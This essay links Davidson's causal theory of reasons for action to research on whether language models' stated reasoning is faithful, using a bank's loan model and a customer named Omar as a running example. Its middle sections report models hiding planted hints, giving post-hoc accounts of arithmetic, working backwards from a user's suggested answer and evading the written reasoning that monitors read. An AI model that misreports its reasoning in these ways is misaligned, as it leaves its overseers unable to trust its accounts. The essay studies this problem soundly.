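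Davidson argues that, of the reasons you had for an act, the one you acted on is the one that caused it. The "because" in "You did it because you wanted him out of the way" is therefore causal.

According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson did most to overturn the view, held by many philosophers at the time, that reasons couldn't be causes. One of his opponents, A. I. Melden, thought that a reason explains an act by showing what kind of act it is. When we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal a turn, we see the movement as part of a practice with rules. Davidson agrees that reasons let us redescribe acts in this way. But suppose the driver knew he ought to signal and raised his arm only to wave to a friend. The rules and his knowledge of them are the same as before. Melden could correctly reply that the driver wasn't signalling this time, but he would still have to explain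 what makes the movement a signal in one case and not in the other.

Other opponents argued that causes require laws, and that no strict laws connect reasons with acts. Davidson replied that if one event caused another, some law covers them, but it needn't use the words we used to describe them. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages. Similarly, the law that covers a decision may be about neurons rather than desires. Davidson required less than Hempel, who wanted a law that links knocks on desks with spilt ink.

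### The climber's grip

A reason can cause an act and still not be the reason for which someone did it. In a 1973 paper, Davidson describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief so unnerve him that he loosens his hold without choosing to. They caused him to let go and would have been reasons for letting go, but he didn't do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

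Davidson concluded that reasons must cause an act in the right way, and he despaired of spelling out that way. We might also require that the climber's want and belief make him want to loosen his hold, and that this new want cause him to do so. But each of these steps could also go wrong through nerves. This is a serious gap in the causal account. It gives Melden little support, though, because the example seems to go wrong in how the desire leads to the movement, which is also a causal matter.

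The same thing can happen when we test a language model. If we delete the debts from Omar's file and the recommendation changes, it may have changed because his debts no longer count against him, or only because the form is now incomplete. It is safer to replace the figure with a smaller one and to check that larger debts count more against him.

Davidson's account also assumes that whoever acts has beliefs and desires, and philosophers disagree about whether language models do. We don't have to settle that to find out whether the debts produced the recommendation.

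### Three readings of one sentence

"I recommend refusing this loan because he has large debts" may offer evidence that Omar won't repay, just as "because" introduces evidence in "She must like Ann, because she typed Ann's script". It may instead justify the refusal under the bank's policy. It explains the output only if it reports what produced the recommendation.

To test the report, we change Omar's debts and run the model again, then do the same with something the model didn't cite, such as his postcode.

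| | The model cites the factor | The model doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing it changes the recommendation | The report is right about this factor | The report leaves out a cause |
| Changing it makes no difference | The report is probably wrong | The report is probably right to leave it out |

We put "probably" in the bottom row because the debts and the postcode may each be enough for a refusal, in which case we would have to change both to see any difference.

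Language models also generate text partly at random, so the recommendation may vary from run to run. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run therefore can't settle whether a stated reason is faithful, meaning that it matches what determines the model's behaviour. The remedy is to run each version many times and compare how often each output occurs.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) did this for thousands of naturally occurring behaviours. In one case, the language model Gemma had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. When the parameters were named "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min", Gemma made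 this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The evidence that the names misled Gemma came from this experiment, not from anything Gemma wrote about itself.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can't test every factor that a model might have left out of its stated reasons, so they often introduce one themselves. In an early test by Miles Turpin and colleagues, described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), the order of the options in a prompt favoured a particular answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that answer, but their written reasoning never mentioned the order.

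Newer models write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. Two such models answered multiple-choice questions with and without one of six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's data. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably made the difference, so an accurate report would mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this test Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it. When further training made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

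Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 10,276 cases, a model switched its answer to the one a hint suggested. The model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 percent of these cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 40 to 90 percent. Models acknowledged 79 percent of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 36 percent of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

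These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent here, against 39 percent in the earlier study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the AI judge scoring the reasoning used a broader definition of acknowledging a hint. A different scoring method raised the overall figure from 70 to 83 percent. The rates are better evidence that omissions are common than of their exact frequency.

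It also matters whether we read the model's reasoning or only its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model. In 55 percent of them, the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the final answer did not. In 12 percent, neither did. A customer who sees only the final answer would miss most of these influences.

Even reasoning that mentions a hint may not report its effect. A model can write that a professor favours option C and then argue for C as if the professor's opinion had made no difference. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, therefore looked for more than a mention. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with clues to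 the user's preferences. Among the answers that followed a clue, they counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the clue.

Every model did so less often when the clue came from a tool, such as one that fetches the user's emails, than when the user's own message contained the same text. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model also did so less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material than when it read a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably remove the difference between tools and messages. These results are worrying for anyone who relies on written reasoning to oversee AI agents, since agents get much of their information through tools. But the results come from open-weight models and may not hold for the strongest closed ones.

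A model whose reports are good in tests with planted hints may report badly elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved models' reports by 35 percentage points in tests with hints but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. They had more success training models to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change their behaviour. This skill carried over to new kinds of prompt and to planted hints not included in the training.

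Unreliable reports can still be useful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that reading a model's explanation helped people and AI judges predict its answers to altered questions. Woodward would count that in the explanations' favour. But a false report about Omar's debts could also help people predict the model's answers, if debts and postcodes tend to go together.

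### Carrying the one

In the hint experiments, the reports mostly fail by leaving something out. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a report that seems to be false. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 and, when asked how, described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The researchers also traced the model's activations as it did the sum, and found two parallel paths. One estimated that the total was near 92. The other computed the last digit of the total, which is 5 when the numbers being added end in 6 and 9. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

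Claude's description justifies the answer, since anyone who follows the school method will get 95. It is also partly right as a report of what the model did, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the researchers found no sign that it carried the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, and learned to do sums separately. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the researchers' method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

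In another example, the written reasoning reverses the direction of explanation. Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate, and multiply it by 5. The user had suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that the answer was therefore 4. The text presents the cosine as the reason for the answer, but Claude's activations showed that it had worked backwards from the user's suggestion, dividing 4 by 5 to get the cosine. As with the flagpole and its shadow, the arithmetic works equally well both ways, so reading the text more carefully wouldn't reveal the mistake.

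### How well do people know their own reasons?

People also give false reports about themselves. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which people seemed not to know what had affected them. In one, people who feared snakes watched slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock, but not when they saw a snake. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew that the sounds weren't their heartbeat. Yet the two groups did not differ in how frightened of snakes they said they were.

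In another experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had freely chosen to do so moved towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. People who don't know that their opinion has changed can hardly explain why it did.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe the mental processes behind their choices and judgements. Instead, they infer a plausible cause, and they are right when the real cause happens to be plausible. This resembles Anthropic's suggestion about how Claude explains sums. A report can therefore be true even if nobody observed the process it describes. If Omar's debts did produce the recommendation, then "because he has large debts" is a true explanation, even if the model wrote it only because banks' letters often say such things.

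Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson hadn't defined the processes that people supposedly can't observe, and that several of the experiments behind their view used the wrong statistical tests. A reanalysis of one experiment found clear evidence that people did know what had influenced them. It is also hard to infer what influenced an individual from a comparison of groups. If one group hears false heartbeats and another doesn't, the comparison shows the sounds' average effect, but a particular person who denies their influence may be right. Individual cases are easier to study in language models, because we can rerun the same prompt without the hint.

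Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1984 that verbal reports can again be "a rich source of data", as *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* quotes them. They trusted what people say while working on a problem more than their answers to questions about it afterwards. This distinction is relevant to language models too. Claude had already given the answer when it described how it had added 36 and 59, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and may help to produce it.

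### When the writing does the work

A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, and its input for each piece includes everything it has written so far. It can therefore use its own text as we use paper for long multiplication. If it can't solve a problem without writing down the intermediate results, those results are among the causes of its answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) investigates other cases, in which the answer is fixed before the reasoning begins.

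*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) measured how much a model's answers depend on its written steps. The researchers took correct solutions, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. A small version of Gemma then gave a wrong answer only 3.9 percent of the time on school maths problems, compared with 22.3 percent on exam questions from many subjects and 40.9 percent on harder reasoning problems.

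Jia and Mu altered the problems in different ways, changing numbers or operations in the maths problems and inserting false statements in the others. But the model went wrong 64.5 percent of the time when they changed numbers in difficult arithmetic problems, and only 6.5 percent of the time when they inserted false statements into the school maths. The difficulty of the task therefore seems to matter much more than the kind of alteration. All three models in the study were small, and a stronger model might find most of these problems easy.

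Sometimes the model wrote that the altered step was wrong and corrected it, which it couldn't have done without using the text. A correct answer therefore doesn't always mean that the model ignored the altered step, and the experiment may underestimate how much the written reasoning matters.

This is a good reply to the claim that written reasoning is always just a story. But Jia and Mu point out that showing that the text constrains the answer doesn't show that it reports the model's internal computation. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) adds that a model may rely both on its text and on processes that don't appear in it.

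Suppose the bank's model writes "Omar's debts are too high" and then recommends refusal. If we change the sentence to "Omar's debts are manageable", the model recommends approval, so the sentence helped to produce the refusal. But the model may have written that sentence because of his postcode, and might have called the same debts manageable if he had lived elsewhere. The bank therefore has to change the debts and the postcode in Omar's file to see what the model writes, and also change what the model writes to see what it recommends.
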